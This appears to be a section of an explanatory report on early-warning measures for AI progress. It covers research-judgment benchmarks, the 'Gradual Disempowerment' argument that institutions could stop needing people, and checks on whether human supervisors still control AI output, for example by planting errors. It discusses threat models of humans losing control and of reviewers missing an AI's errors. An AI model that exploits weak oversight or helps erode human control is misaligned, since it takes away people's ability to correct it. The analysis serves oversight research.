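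Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but both scored close to chance on *TASTE*. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably. Even so, a developer can't assume that a strong agent shares experts' judgment about which safety projects to pursue.

Another test of research judgment had nearly the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The saving in computing is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.15-fold to 4.4-fold.

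The tests differ in how they determine the right answer. TasteVal uses whether an experiment improved the result, while *TASTE* relies on other people's opinions. Anthropic has built automated safety researchers for problems where a benchmark also shows whether a fix works. It cites an argument that automating research is more dangerous where people have to judge the results, because they can miss the AI's errors. Much research on making models stronger has a score to aim for, so AI could speed up that work well before it can judge which safety research is worth doing. A threshold defined as matching one average employee would hide this difference.

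Sherburn's results also show how much the timing of a warning depends on the unit of measurement. The best models' advantage, measured by the computing they save, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their advantage in final scores showed no change of pace, so someone who followed only the scores would have seen nothing unusual in 2026. Extra computing probably improves scores less and less as they rise, so a small gain in score can be worth a large saving in computing.

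### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an earlier paper led by Kulveit, argues more generally that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. People have influence through voting, buying things and owning companies, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may strike, leave or refuse orders if it treats them badly enough. Once AI can do their work, the government has less to lose by ignoring them.

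Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers have less reason to support laws that protect them, and a government that collects most of its tax from AI businesses has more reason to listen to them. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

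Workflow substitutability is the relevant measure here because the argument depends on whether an institution can manage without people. A top score on a science exam is weak evidence of that. A ministry might keep every caseworker while models pass one exam after another, then hand most of its decisions to models in years when exam scores barely rise because they are already near the maximum.

But a test of whether replacement saves money would also give late warning. In the invoice example, the stronger model cost $7.80 per invoice and the clerk $7, so the company had no reason to switch. If the clerks went on strike, the company would compare the $7.80 with the cost of leaving suppliers unpaid, which could be far higher. So the clerks would lose much of the bargaining power that striking gives them before any of them lost a job, and neither payroll data nor the replacement condition would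 show it.

Pay is also a poor guide to which steps matter. Officers who can refuse an unlawful order, or officials who can stop a deportation, earn a tiny share of a country's wages. An evaluator interested in human influence would need to list such steps separately and check whether the person at each step can still stop the result. A count of the people involved would include the physicians in the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilot, who can no longer stop a mistake.

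Critics reply that people don't need to work to have influence. Retired people vote and receive pensions, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. If AI systems serve their users loyally, people could also use them to follow what governments are doing and organise against changes they dislike. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this reply, arguing that votes and property rights depend on institutions that would also be under pressure. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work. However, Norway is only a partial test, because it still needed its people to run the country.

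Narayanan and Kapoor instead forecast that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, handing steps over to AI would shift people's influence from doing the work to directing it. Evaluators could check this by recording how often supervisors change or reject what an AI proposes, and by planting errors to see whether they notice, since supervisors who approve everything, including the planted errors, have little control.

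This argument doesn't prove that the loss of influence will happen. It combines many plausible steps, and no country has yet handed enough work to AI to test them together. But the changes it describes are worth recording now, because an institution that has dismissed the staff who understood a process would find it hard to go back to doing the work without AI.

### How much time a response takes

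A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Security staff can install an update in days, but a hospital may need years to replace an old records system. If the UK had waited for evidence of attacks with cheap AI, its first warning would have come when organisations were already reporting incidents. AISI's April result came about five months before reported incidents began to rise, although it concerned a different model and a more difficult kind of attack.

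A hospital security team that treated every peak result as an emergency would also soon run out of money and credibility, because models set new records constantly and most are irrelevant to any particular hospital. The team could instead use peak results to decide what to prepare for, and the price and reliability of downloadable models to decide how soon.

Peak scores may not reflect gradual changes at all. If a public service handed 2% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year, after 20 years AI would be making about a third of the decisions people once made. No single year's change would look alarming, and the best score on every benchmark might have stayed the same. Only a record of who made which decisions, kept from the beginning, would show how far the service had changed.
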